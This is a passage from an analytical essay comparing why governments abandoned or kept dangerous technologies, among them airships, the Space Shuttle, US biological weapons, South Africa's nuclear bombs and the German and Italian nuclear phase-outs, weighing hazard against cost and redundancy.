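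The best evidence that hazard mattered comes from J. T. C. Moore-Brabazon, a pioneer pilot who had sat on the inquiry. In the same debate, he said that the inquiry had shaken his enthusiasm for airships "terribly". He doubted that anyone could find 100 passengers for an airship filled with hydrogen, and he thought Britain could not afford helium, the safe gas that the Americans used. In his view, an airship had no military purpose, so it had to cover its costs. The danger therefore counted against airships partly because it hurt their commercial prospects, as the sonic boom did for the American supersonic airliner.

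The accident also deprived the programme of much of the expertise it needed to continue. MacDonald told the Commons that nearly all the leading airship experts in government service had died in R101. If they had survived, the Air Ministry would have lost only one ship, the sort of loss Hoare had allowed for in 1926.

But R101 was disappointing even before it burned. Sir John Simon, who had chaired the inquiry, told the Commons that the designers had expected the gas to lift 150 tons and the ship itself to weigh 90, leaving 60 tons for fuel, crew, passengers and everything else. The finished ship weighed 113 tons and the gas lifted 148, so the useful lift was only 35 tons, and the first leg, to Egypt, needed 25 tons of fuel. The engineers had to cut R101 in two and insert another section before it could attempt the journey.

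Safety measures account for some of the missing lift. Hoare said the designers had repeatedly altered the ship to increase its margin of safety, knowing each change made it heavier. They also chose heavy diesel engines because they feared petrol vapour in the tropics. Helium lifts about 7 per cent less than hydrogen, so on Simon's figures using it would have reduced the gross lift to about 137 tons and the useful lift to 24, less than the weight of the fuel needed to reach Egypt. However, R100 was also short of lift, despite having petrol engines and a more conventional design. Both ships lifted less efficiently than Germany's smaller Graf Zeppelin, according to *HM Airship R100* (2012).

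The sums also suggest that ministers no longer valued airships much. The saving of £110,000 was less than a fifth of 1 per cent of the cuts, and the government had spent about £2.4 million on airships since 1920 (Hansard (1931)). Sassoon estimated in another answer that preserving R100's bare frame would have cost only about £1,000 a year before overheads (Hansard (1931)). He later said that corrosion would have made the ship unfit for long flights within two years, and that the government was keeping the door open. In April 1933, however, the policy was still to hold a "watching brief", at a net cost of some £10,000 a year (Hansard (1933)). Ministers had described the decision as a halt, but it became an abandonment without any announcement.

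The passenger scheme probably ended because of the hazard, and R100 was probably scrapped to save money. The first conclusion is only moderately certain. Without the fire, the scheme would have entered the crisis of August 1931 with its experts and its minister alive, but also with two ships that could not carry enough and a request for a third. The Economy Committee would have had more spending to cut. The fire may therefore have brought the end forward by less than a year. Even if the scheme had survived the crisis, it would have had to compete with Imperial Airways, which had been flying to India in stages since 1929.

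Britain's earlier record also suggests that a fatal crash was not enough to make the government give up airships permanently. In August 1921 the airship R38 broke up over Hull, killing 44 people. The government was already closing down its airship work to save money, but it started again within three years because the Empire still lacked a fast way to reach India.

### Akron and Macon

The US Navy filled its rigid airships with helium, which does not burn, so its experience shows how such airships fared without the hazard of hydrogen fires. It built Akron and Macon to scout ahead of the fleet. Each was 785 feet long and could launch and recover small fighter aeroplanes in flight.

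Akron crashed in a storm off New Jersey on 4 April 1933. All but three of the people on board died, most of them in the cold water, because the ship carried almost no life jackets. The dead included Rear Admiral William Moffett, the head of naval aviation and the airship's chief advocate in Washington. Eight years earlier, a thunderstorm had destroyed the Navy's Shenandoah and killed 14 people. The Navy still went ahead with Macon, which first flew 17 days after the loss of Akron and joined the fleet that summer.

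Macon's upper tail fin failed off California on 12 February 1935, and the airship settled into the sea. This time the crew had life jackets and rafts, and 81 of the 83 men survived. The Navy never built another large rigid airship. The number of deaths probably didn't decide the matter, because the programme had continued after an earlier accident that killed 73 people.

The hazard of airships mattered to the Navy largely because repeated losses made the ships expensive. Storms had destroyed three of the four rigid airships it had operated, and it had also lost 16 men on R38, which it had agreed to buy. Akron cost about $5.4 million and flew for 1,696 hours, so its construction alone cost roughly $3,200 per flight hour. Sailors could survive a wreck, as Macon's crew showed, but the Navy still had to replace the ship.

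The Navy had less and less reason to build rigid airships. In exercises in 1934 the fleet's umpires repeatedly ruled that Macon had been shot down. The Catalina, a long-range flying boat, first flew six weeks after Macon sank, and the Navy could buy about two dozen of them for the price of an airship like Macon. In 1936 a committee of engineers under William Durand studied the accidents and recommended that the Navy continue to build rigid airships, but the Navy still did not want them, even with expert advice that it could manage the danger.

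The US Navy kept using smaller airships. During the Second World War it flew more than a hundred blimps, which have no rigid frame, to protect convoys from submarines. They were cheap and could stay with a convoy for longer than aeroplanes could. We can be fairly confident that the Navy gave up its large airships because they were poor value as scouts once flying boats could do the work. Hazard contributed to the decision because accidents destroyed expensive airships.

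### The Hindenburg and American helium

Germany had the most experience with airships and the best safety record. The Graf Zeppelin had flown over a million miles without killing a passenger, and in 1936 the larger Hindenburg carried paying passengers to North and South America for an airline the state had helped set up. On 6 May 1937 the Hindenburg caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, and burned in about half a minute. Thirteen passengers, 22 crew members and a man on the ground died. Davison compares the disaster's effect on the public with that of the R101 crash.

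The Hindenburg accident of 1937 is the strongest airship case for hazard as the reason for abandonment. Demand was good, and the return flight was fully booked. No aeroplane carried passengers across the North Atlantic until Pan American began its flying-boat service in the summer of 1939. Germany nevertheless withdrew the Graf Zeppelin within weeks of the accident and never again sold tickets for a hydrogen airship.

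After the Hindenburg fire, Germany tried to make its airships safer rather than give them up. Its next ship, a second Graf Zeppelin, was nearly ready, and the designers reduced the planned number of passengers from 72 to 40 so that it could fly with helium. The United States controlled almost all of the world's supply and had long restricted exports. Congress allowed sales for peaceful use after the fire, and Germany arranged to buy some. But after German troops marched into Austria in March 1938, Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, refused to approve the sale because he believed that Germany might use the gas in war. President Roosevelt could not complete the sale without Ickes's approval.

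The German air ministry then filled the ship with hydrogen anyway. Between September 1938 and August 1939 the ship made about thirty flights without paying passengers, some of them to listen for British radar. The state evidently accepted a risk of fire for a crew on government business that it would not accept for the public. In the spring of 1940 Hermann Göring, the air minister, had both surviving Zeppelins broken up so that their aluminium could be used in warplanes.

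Hazard was the deciding reason passenger flights ended in 1937 (high confidence). Germany scrapped the airships in 1940 for other reasons: they had no civilian work, the war had closed the Atlantic to them, and the air force wanted the metal. If the Hindenburg had not been flammable, it would probably have kept flying until September 1939, about two years longer, and long-range aeroplanes would have taken its passengers after the war.

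### Aeroplanes also crashed

Aeroplanes also killed people throughout these years, but no government proposed to give them up. In July 1930, eleven weeks before R101 crashed, a small airliner broke up over Meopham in Kent, killing all six people on board. The government published the investigation report, its first published report on an air accident in Britain, and airlines continued to operate.

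Six deaths are far fewer than R101's 48, so the Comet, a later British aircraft, makes a better comparison. It was the first jet airliner and, like R101, had state backing and was a source of considerable national pride. Between May 1953 and April 1954 three Comets broke up in the air, killing 99 people, about twice as many as died on R101. The government withdrew the aircraft's certificate, and engineers put a complete fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its internal pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. The manufacturer strengthened the cabin, and a new version entered service in 1958.

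The governments of 1931 and 1954 operated under different conditions, but two differences between the machines probably matter more. Airlines wanted jets, so a repaired Comet had customers. Engineers could also test one Comet fuselage to destruction and still have others, whereas the Air Ministry had only one airship left and had lost most of the people who knew how to build another. Dread of fire may also have made deaths in an airship weigh more heavily, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the US Navy also gave up its airships, which contained nothing that could burn in that way.

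### The Space Shuttle after Challenger

The Shuttle programme lost two crews, 17 years apart, and the government reacted differently each time. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke up shortly after launch on the Shuttle's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. NASA redesigned the booster rocket joint that had failed, Congress paid for a replacement orbiter, and flights resumed in September 1988. The government kept the programme but limited its use, moving commercial satellites and most military ones back to ordinary rockets, which could launch them without risking a crew.

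After the Challenger accident, advisers warned NASA that its orbiters were still experimental vehicles and probably always would be. SpaceRef's *Understanding Columbia and fixing NASA* describes how the agency went back to treating them as routine transport while it hurried to build the International Space Station. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up while returning to Earth from the 113th shuttle flight because a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch.

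The Shuttle's loss rate was lower after the second accident, at two in 113 flights (1.8 per cent), than after the first, at one in 25 (4 per cent). Columbia also showed that NASA had not mended its habits, which the loss rate does not reflect. Even so, the hazard alone does not easily explain why the government continued the programme in 1986 but in 2004 set a date for its retirement.

The Shuttle's purpose had changed more. In 1986 the United States was competing with the Soviet Union and had no other way of putting people into space. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) points out that the end of the Cold War had removed the most important political reason for American human spaceflight, and nothing as strong had replaced it. By 2003 Russia was a partner, and its Soyuz capsules were already carrying crews to the International Space Station.

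### What the Columbia board recommended

Some of the board's staff, and perhaps some members, thought at first that the Shuttle should never fly again. That view faded during the investigation, according to The Space Review's *The decision to retire the Space Shuttle*. The board concluded that the Shuttle "is not inherently unsafe", the aviation journalist Warwick reported at the time. The board recommended that NASA recertify the Shuttle before flying it beyond 2010, which meant checking everything from the materials to the complete systems to show that the ageing vehicle could still fly safely. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said that the Shuttle might fail these checks or that the checks might prove too expensive.

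The board chose 2010 because its members believed that NASA would have finished the space station by then, not because they expected the orbiters to wear out. They had also found that NASA's managers kept moving the retirement date according to progress on a replacement, rather than mainly according to the condition of the vehicles. When NASA cancelled the X-33, a possible forerunner of a successor, in 2001, it moved the date from 2012 to 2020. The board wanted the requirement to force a proper decision.

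In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that the Shuttle would return to flight, complete the station and then retire around the end of the decade. The money saved would help pay for a return to the Moon. According to The Space Review, the administration's exact motive is unclear, but the board's recommendation probably influenced the decision.

### Why the Shuttle retired in 2011

The timing of the Shuttle's retirement is evidence that hazard ended the programme. In 2002 NASA was preparing to fly the Shuttle until 2020, but less than a year after the Columbia accident the president brought its retirement forward by about ten years. The accident board had also found NASA's management unfit to run the Shuttle safely beyond the short term, as Universe Today's *Columbia accident report released* notes, and wanted a replacement as soon as possible. The government then accepted a worse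 substitute, which usually points to hazard. From 2011 until 2020 NASA could send astronauts to the International Space Station only by buying seats on Soyuz, which carried three people and very little cargo.

Despite the danger, NASA flew the Shuttle 22 more times after the president's announcement. At the rate of loss up to 2003, the chance of killing another crew over that many flights was about one in three. At NASA's later estimate of about 1 in 90 per flight, it was still more than one in five. The government accepted this risk because its foreign partners were waiting for it to finish the station and only the Shuttle could carry the remaining large parts. The last three flights took place in 2011, after the date by which the board had wanted the Shuttle recertified, and Congress had asked for the final one.

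The Hubble Space Telescope is a smaller case, in which hazard alone stopped a mission until enough people wanted the result. Two days after the president's speech, NASA cancelled a flight to repair the telescope, mainly because a damaged Shuttle in that orbit could not reach the space station for shelter. Astronomers and members of Congress protested. A new administrator restored the flight in 2006, and it went ahead in 2009, with a second Shuttle on standby for a rescue.

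Retirement also spared NASA some safety work. The Return to Flight Task Group, which NASA appointed to check its repairs, noted that the president's decision had superseded some of the board's 29 recommendations. Because the Shuttle would not fly beyond 2010, NASA had little need for a plan to keep it safe until 2020.

The administration also had a financial reason to end the Shuttle programme. The programme cost about $200 billion in 2010 prices, or roughly $1.5 billion for each of its 135 flights, though that average includes money already spent by 2004. NASA estimated that adding one more flight cost about $450 million, but this understated what closing the programme would save, because most of the workforce had to stay whether or not the Shuttle flew. Retiring the Shuttle would save its entire annual budget, around $4 billion in 2004, and Bush could not pay for a return to the Moon without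 that money. The gap in American crewed flight was supposed to last about four years, but it lasted nine because the Shuttle's successor ran late and the next president cancelled the programme it belonged to.

Hazard and cost were probably both decisive in the timing of the Shuttle's retirement (moderate confidence). If the Shuttle had been safe for its crew, it would not have needed costly recertification, and NASA would probably have flown it until a successor was ready, as it had always planned. If the Shuttle had been cheap, the Moon programme would not have needed its budget, and NASA could have paid to recertify it. The danger brought the retirement forward, but the government still waited until the Shuttle had finished building the space station.

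## Working technologies that states gave up

The three best candidates for a technology that a state gave up while it still worked and had a use are American biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969, South Africa's nuclear weapons, which it dismantled around 1990, and Germany's nuclear power stations, the last of which closed in 2023. The Space Shuttle is a weaker candidate because it had finished its main job by the time it retired.

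### What the American germ weapons could do

By the late 1960s the US Army had weapons that used five disease organisms and two toxins, which are poisons made by organisms. Some would kill people and others would make them ill for days or weeks. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in such weapons, describes the military's trials in *Biological warfare*, a 2000 book review in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1964 the military released infectious bacteria over the Pacific near tugboats carrying caged monkeys. In the largest test the cloud stayed infectious for more than 60 miles. Tucker concludes that the trials showed an attack on a whole city's population was feasible.

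Others are less sure. In *nixon decision of 1969*, an exchange of emails with the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, Hoffman (2010) reported reading several thousand pages of documents on the trials. The documents described success over wide areas, but their author had worked on the programme. Hoffman had also found a memo about errors in the programme's casualty estimates, some of which were wrong by a factor of ten. Meselson had heard second-hand that an Army general considered the reports inaccurate and the trials unsatisfactory. The weapons could probably have infected many people, but planners had less reason to trust the predicted numbers.

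The stock was also small. In October 1969 Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a White House meeting that the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents. Nixon mainly gave up a tested capability and a factory.

### The review of 1969

The US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons on 30 April 1969 because he expected criticism of them to grow. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, ordered the review four weeks later. Wampler (2001) published Laird's memorandum and the papers that followed in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*.

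The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, summarised the results in October. They described biological weapons as cheap, hard to control and unreliable, and concluded that the lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility". If an enemy attacked with germs, the United States would need time to notice and more time to strike back, and its own germs would then take time to cause disease. The weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep only defensive research.

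*NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the National Security Council's minutes of the 30 October meeting, shows how little support the Joint Chiefs had. Kissinger asked why anyone would need biological weapons in a war in which the United States was already using nuclear ones. Vannoy replied that it would depend on how much destruction was wanted, and that a strict nuclear arms treaty might one day leave the country facing a strong Soviet germ arsenal without one of its own. He also suggested using a non-lethal agent to capture an island, though he conceded that some children, old people and sick people would die. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, objected that there was little evidence the weapon would work even for that.

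Money was hardly an issue. Vannoy said that the plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas spent about $5 million a year making agents for research. At that rate, what the government had spent on the nuclear aircraft would have funded the plant for two centuries. A full capability would have required a larger programme, but the NSC staff objected not to its price but to the political damage it would cause and its doubtful military value.

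Nixon announced on 25 November that the United States would give up all biological weapons and destroy its stocks.

### Why Nixon gave them up

Nixon said publicly that the weapons were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and might cause global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons "demonstrably false", since the trials had shown fairly predictable results and none of the American agents spread from person to person. Tucker is right about the epidemics. But the NSC staff had made a narrower claim, that nobody could be confident of confining the effects even within a large target area. That could be true of an agent that is not contagious, and this uncertainty made the weapons less useful to military commanders.

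Nixon gave unpredictable spread as his reason for renunciation, but it was probably not the deciding one. He might sincerely have acted on a mistaken fear of epidemics if the White House had misunderstood the trials, but the physicist Richard Garwin told Hoffman that the president's scientific advisers, including himself, had seen all the results. They recommended renunciation anyway. Michael Guhin, who assembled the decision papers for Kissinger, thought Nixon might have received a summary of the trials but had decided on broader grounds.

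Tucker finds it more plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". A country that could not afford nuclear weapons might be able to afford biological ones, and the United States would discourage such a country by declaring biological weapons useless. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a state could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones. On Tucker's account, hazard did decide the matter, and the weapons were dangerous because they worked. However, the NSC staff left this argument out of their assessment of the weapons' usefulness, and the known papers do not show that it persuaded Nixon. The argument would also appeal mainly to a country that already had nuclear weapons, which would lose little if nobody had biological ones.

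Public opinion influenced the timing. Critics were attacking the government for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and in 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah had gone wrong and killed some 3,000 sheep. The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged the White House to publicize a renunciation widely. According to Wampler, the day after the announcement Nixon had Kissinger tell the staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

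The public was at least as angry about chemical weapons, but Nixon kept them. The same review covered about 30,000 tons of lethal chemical agents. Laird recommended destroying the mustard gas, nearly half of the total, and stopping production until a safer type of shell was ready. He still wanted to be able to respond to a Soviet chemical attack in Europe, and the Joint Chiefs wanted that even more. If revulsion or fear of accidents had been enough, Nixon would probably have given up nerve gas before biological weapons, since it had already killed livestock on American soil. The main difference was that the armed forces had a use for nerve gas.

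According to a staff meeting summary in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Laird insisted that officials stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped different chemical and biological programmes together. The first item of Nixon's formal decision, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), abolished the term. Treating the two as separate subjects made it easier to renounce biological weapons while keeping nerve gas.

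The decision on toxins gives weaker support to the idea that military value settled everything. In February 1970 Nixon gave up toxins too, although the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them and Laird wanted to keep any that chemists could make without living organisms. But the Joint Chiefs had judged only one toxin worth further research, so Nixon was again overriding a weak military case.

### A harmless weapon

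The usual test, whether the state would have kept a harmless version, makes no sense for a weapon, which is meant to do harm. For weapons, the test has to be limited to the harm the state did not want. With biological weapons, that harm was the danger to the state's own side, the spread of the weapons to poorer states, and the disgust of voters and allies.

The government would probably have kept Pine Bluff without those drawbacks, because the plant was cheap, the Joint Chiefs wanted it, and agencies seldom give up a small programme merely because it is redundant. It would probably have accepted the drawbacks if it had not had nuclear weapons. In 1944, before anyone had an atomic bomb, Winston Churchill asked the Americans for 500,000 anthrax bombs so that Britain could retaliate if Germany used germs first. The United States built a large factory in Indiana to make the anthrax, but the war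 ended before it was ready.

Hazard and redundancy were therefore probably both decisive (moderate confidence). Under the decision rule, the benefit minus the cost was so small that a modest weighted hazard could exceed it. Governments often keep useless weapons, which critics overlook when they say that the United States only gave up a useless one. But we can infer little from this case about what Nixon would have done if the Pentagon had considered biological weapons essential.

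The decision was also partly reversible. Ronald Spiers of the State Department told the October meeting that restarting production from nothing would take two or three years. Defensive research continued, and some of it was hard to distinguish from offensive research. Wampler adds that the CIA violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of agents, which a Senate investigation exposed in 1975. He thinks such ambiguities led the Soviet Union, which secretly continued its own programme, to suspect that the Americans had never stopped.

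Still, the decision led quickly to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. A purely economic cancellation would not have done this. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Tucker returned to the subject in *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002), which examines the decision's unintended consequences as well as its causes. In his earlier review, he had rejected the charge that Nixon was naive, because he thought many more states would have sought germ weapons if the United States had kept its own.

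### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s and scrapped them in 1990 and 1991, according to *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman, 2001). It is the only state to have dismantled nuclear weapons it made itself. President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the weapons or their dismantling until 24 March 1993, as *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian, 1995) recounts. Some authors therefore date the disarmament to 1993.

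In the 1970s South Africa's white minority government feared an attack by forces in Angola backed by the Soviet Union and Cuba, and the West was unwilling to defend it. The government never meant to win a war with its nuclear bombs, but planned to reveal or test one if an invasion threatened, in the hope that the United States would step in to prevent a nuclear war.

By 1989 that danger had mostly gone. Under an agreement signed in December 1988, some 50,000 Cuban soldiers were leaving Angola and South Africa was giving up Namibia. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* points out that Angola could no longer count on Soviet and Cuban help and so posed no real military threat. De Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation. Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, contrasts the view that South Africa disarmed because the threat had receded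 with the view that it disarmed as a signal to Western democracies.

Both explanations are probably needed. South Africa could have kept six bombs in a vault at little expense after Cuban troops left, so the fact that they were no longer needed does not explain why it destroyed them. The rewards of joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in July 1991, explain that decision. But the government had kept building bombs through years of sanctions, so the hope of foreign approval was not enough to stop it while it felt threatened. Liberman, who drew on dozens of interviews, also points to the internal politics of the organisations involved.

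The government may also have wanted to keep its successor from inheriting the bomb. De Klerk was beginning talks with the African National Congress, Nelson Mandela's party, which was likely to win any free election. He denied that this influenced him, though The National Interest suggests that it probably influenced his security officials. The government destroyed most of the programme's documents before announcing that it had existed, which would have kept the designs from everyone, not just the ANC.

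South Africa seems to have given up its bombs mainly because a change in its security and politics turned a useful weapon into an obstacle (high confidence that this mattered more than hazard or cost, lower confidence about which part of the change mattered most). There had been no accident, and a bomb was no more dangerous to the people of Luanda or Johannesburg in 1990 than in 1982. If fear of an ANC bomb played a part, the fear was about who would own it. The government had already spent most of the money, which was never a large sum for a state at war.

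### How Germany left nuclear power, rejoined and left again

Germany's reactors were civilian machines in daily use, so the ordinary test applies to them. Their owners had long since paid for them, they ran reliably, and in 2010 they supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity.

In West Germany, farmers and students occupied the building site of a nuclear plant at Wyhl in 1975, and opposition to nuclear power was one of the causes that brought the Green party together in 1980. After Chernobyl, the Social Democrats also decided that Germany should give up nuclear power. When the two parties governed together, they negotiated a phase-out with the electricity companies, and this agreement became law in April 2002. The law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. Under these limits, the last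 reactor would have closed in the early 2020s.

In October 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats extended the lives of Germany's reactors, by eight years for the seven oldest and fourteen for the other ten. Within four days of the earthquake in Japan on 11 March 2011, Merkel had ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months, and they never restarted. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close the rest in stages by the end of 2022.

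This is the best example so far of hazard as a deciding reason, because neither the value of the reactors nor their running costs had changed in the eight months between the two decisions. The decision changed because ministers and voters saw the reactors as more dangerous, or gave the danger more weight. The physical danger had not increased. A government commission of reactor experts reported in May that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been.

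### What the exit cost

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated that the first closures cost society €3–8 billion a year. Most of this was the value of the lives lost to air pollution from burning fossil fuels. They used machine learning on hourly data from German power plants to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Comparing this prediction with what happened, they found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity.

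An earlier version of the study (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths. With its estimate of 1,100 deaths a year, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), this implies a value of at least $7.6 million per life. The published range is lower, which shows that such estimates depend heavily on modelling choices.

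To justify the cost of the nuclear exit by the accidents it would prevent, Germany's government would have had to think an accident between 12 and 32 times as likely as the record suggests. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost about ¥21.5 trillion, then around €180 billion. Avoiding one such accident every 60 years would justify a cost of €3 billion a year, and avoiding one every 22 years would justify €8 billion. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents of this size, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten or so reactors that Germany closed by the end of 2017 would have had one about every 725 years.

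This calculation is crude. The Japanese estimate leaves out some kinds of harm, and an accident in a densely populated part of Germany might cost far more. But even an accident that cost five times as much would still have to be two to six times as likely as the record suggests. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly for the benefits to exceed the costs.

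Ministers may not have known that they were giving up €8 billion a year. Nobody could point to a particular person who had died because a reactor closed, and few politicians discussed coal smoke as a consequence of the exit. If they ignored deaths from pollution, the loss they saw was less than half of the full estimate. Germany therefore gave up something of considerable value because of a hazard, but the people who decided did not see all of that value.

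The companies' losses were easier to see, and their owners went to court. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the exit in most respects, but ruled that companies could claim compensation for investments they had made in reliance on the 2010 extension, and for some of the electricity allotted to them under the 2002 law that they could no longer produce. After another ruling in 2020, the government agreed in March 2021 to pay four companies a total of €2.43 billion, which was less than the low estimate of a single year's cost to society. The Swedish state company Vattenfall received the most, about €1.4 billion, and dropped a separate claim before an international tribunal.

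### How much did Fukushima change?

One objection to treating Germany as a hazard case is that it had decided to leave nuclear power in 2002, nine years before the Fukushima accident. The 2011 law closed the last reactors at about the time the 2002 law would have. On this view, the accident only cancelled a short-lived extension of the reactors' operating lives, and the phase-out would have happened anyway.

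The objection is right about the dates, but the politicians who wrote the 2002 law were also responding to fear of accidents and waste, after 25 years of protest and one disaster. The objection also exaggerates how certain the exit was. Without the Fukushima accident in 2011, the extension would have kept some reactors running into the 2030s, and a later government might have extended their operation again, as other countries have done.

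Party competition is a more serious rival explanation. Baden-Württemberg, a rich southern state with four reactors, voted sixteen days after the earthquake. Merkel's party had governed there since 1953, so she had a strong reason to calm the voters. The party still lost, and the state got Germany's first Green premier. Merkel may have changed course to take an issue away from her opponents rather than because she had changed her mind about reactors, but she said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had altered her view of the risk.

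Even if Merkel closed Germany's reactors to win votes, hazard was still the deciding reason, because closing them would have won her no votes if Germans had thought them harmless. Her dependence on voters does limit how far the case can be generalised. The Greens had spent thirty years building an organisation that could make a governing party lose seats over a distant accident, and the French and American governments faced nothing comparable.

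Germany could also manage without its reactors. In 2010 it exported more electricity than it imported, it had plenty of coal plants, and wind and solar power were growing quickly under generous subsidies. This reduced the cost of closing the reactors but did not eliminate it.

The last three reactors are a separate problem for the hazard explanation. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia cut off most of Germany's gas, and electricity prices reached record levels. The reactors supplied about 6 per cent of the country's electricity and had rarely been so valuable. Chancellor Olaf Scholz, whose coalition included the Greens, extended their operation by only three and a half months, and they closed on 15 April 2023. By then fear of reactors no longer dominated public opinion. In a poll that month for the broadcaster ARD, 59 per cent of respondents thought the closure was wrong and 34 per cent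 thought it was right.

Germany decided to give up nuclear power in 2011 because of the hazard, and it kept to that decision in 2023 partly because everyone had prepared for it. The operators had stopped ordering fuel and had skipped a major safety inspection that a plant due to close did not need, so continuing would have taken money and time. The Greens had opposed reactors since the party was founded and could hardly accept a long extension.

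### Italy's referendums

Italians voted on several narrow questions about nuclear power in November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl. One was whether to repeal the central government's power to impose a site on unwilling local councils, and another concerned payments to towns that accepted a plant. None was about closing the existing reactors. About 80 per cent voted to repeal the siting power, and politicians treated the result as a verdict on nuclear power as a whole. They shut the country's three remaining plants and converted a half-built one at Montalto di Castro to burn oil and gas.

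Hazard was very probably the deciding reason in Italy as well. Converting a half-built station to fossil fuel was unlikely to save money, and there was no new evidence that the reactors worked badly. But Italy gave up less than Germany, because nuclear power had supplied under 5 per cent of its electricity and France was willing to sell it more.

Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned to build new reactors to supply a quarter of Italy's electricity. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan, on a turnout of about 55 per cent. Voters were also deciding whether to repeal a law that helped Berlusconi avoid his criminal trials, and his opponents worked hard to bring people to the polls. The vote blocked a plan rather than ending a working technology, but it is still evidence that fear of an accident can stop a government from adopting one. In 2025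 Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved a bill that would allow reactors again.

### States that changed their minds

Other states have reversed or reconsidered their nuclear exits. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close all its reactors by 2025. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided to keep two of them running until 2035, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the law. In South Korea, President Moon Jae-in announced a phase-out in 2017, and his successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, abandoned it in 2022. Swiss voters banned new reactors in 2017, and in 2025 the Swiss government proposed lifting the ban. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025, and within months its state power company was assessing whether to restart it.

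In Sweden, which has the longest record, more reactors closed because of cost than because of hazard. After a referendum in 1980, parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010, but the government forced only two to close, both at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005. Denmark had long demanded their closure because they were about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen. In 2010 parliament voted to allow new reactors to replace old ones. Between 2015 and 2020, after the political threat had receded, the owners closed four more because low electricity prices and a special tax had made them unprofitable.

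The reversals suggest that the hazard of the reactors had only narrowly outweighed their value. In 2022 gas became expensive and its main supplier became an enemy, while reactors were no safer than before. Concern about the climate had also raised the value of low-carbon electricity. Memories of Fukushima were fading too, which would have made voters give less weight to the risk of an accident. Because all these changes strengthened the case for reactors, nobody can say how much each one contributed to the reversals.

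Germany has not reversed its exit from nuclear power, although Friedrich Merz, chancellor since 2025, has called it a mistake. Workers are dismantling the reactors, and their owners do not want to restart them. Belgium was able to reverse its decision to close two reactors because they were still running.

### What made these technologies possible to give up

| Technology | What could take its place | Who pressed for the end | Deciding reason | Confidence |
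|---|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Scientists, critics of the Vietnam War, nearly every agency | Hazard and redundancy together | Moderate |
| South African nuclear weapons | Nothing, but the threat had receded | Foreign governments | Changed security and politics | High |
| German reactors, 2011 | Coal, imports, wind and solar power | The Greens and a mass movement | Hazard, working through elections | High |
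| Italian reactors, 1987 | Oil, gas and imports | Referendum campaigners | Hazard | High |

In every case where hazard was decisive, the state had another way of getting most of what it wanted, and people outside the programme were campaigning against it. Neither condition is enough on its own to end a technology. France kept nuclear power although it could also have built coal plants, and criticism alone did not end nerve gas programmes. But the German and Italian governments would have had to accept power cuts without substitutes, and the dangers would probably have stayed in technical reports if nobody had campaigned.

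None of these states gave up anything its military leaders considered essential at the time. The German and Italian reactors had no military role. The American Joint Chiefs wanted to keep their germ weapons but could not name a war in which they would need them, and South Africa's generals no longer faced the enemy their bombs were meant to deter.

Of these states, Germany bore the largest cost from giving up a technology because of hazard. Jarvis and colleagues estimate the cost at €3–8 billion a year, much of it from deaths that ministers did not count. That was between 0.1 and 0.25 per cent of Germany's economic output in 2017.

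## Dangerous technologies that states kept

Japan has been restarting its reactors since 2015, even though an accident there led Germany to close its own. Governments that knew of accidents or near-accidents also kept nuclear weapons, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl and, in the Soviet Union, germ weapons.

### Nuclear weapons after two near-accidents

On 24 January 1961, two months before President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

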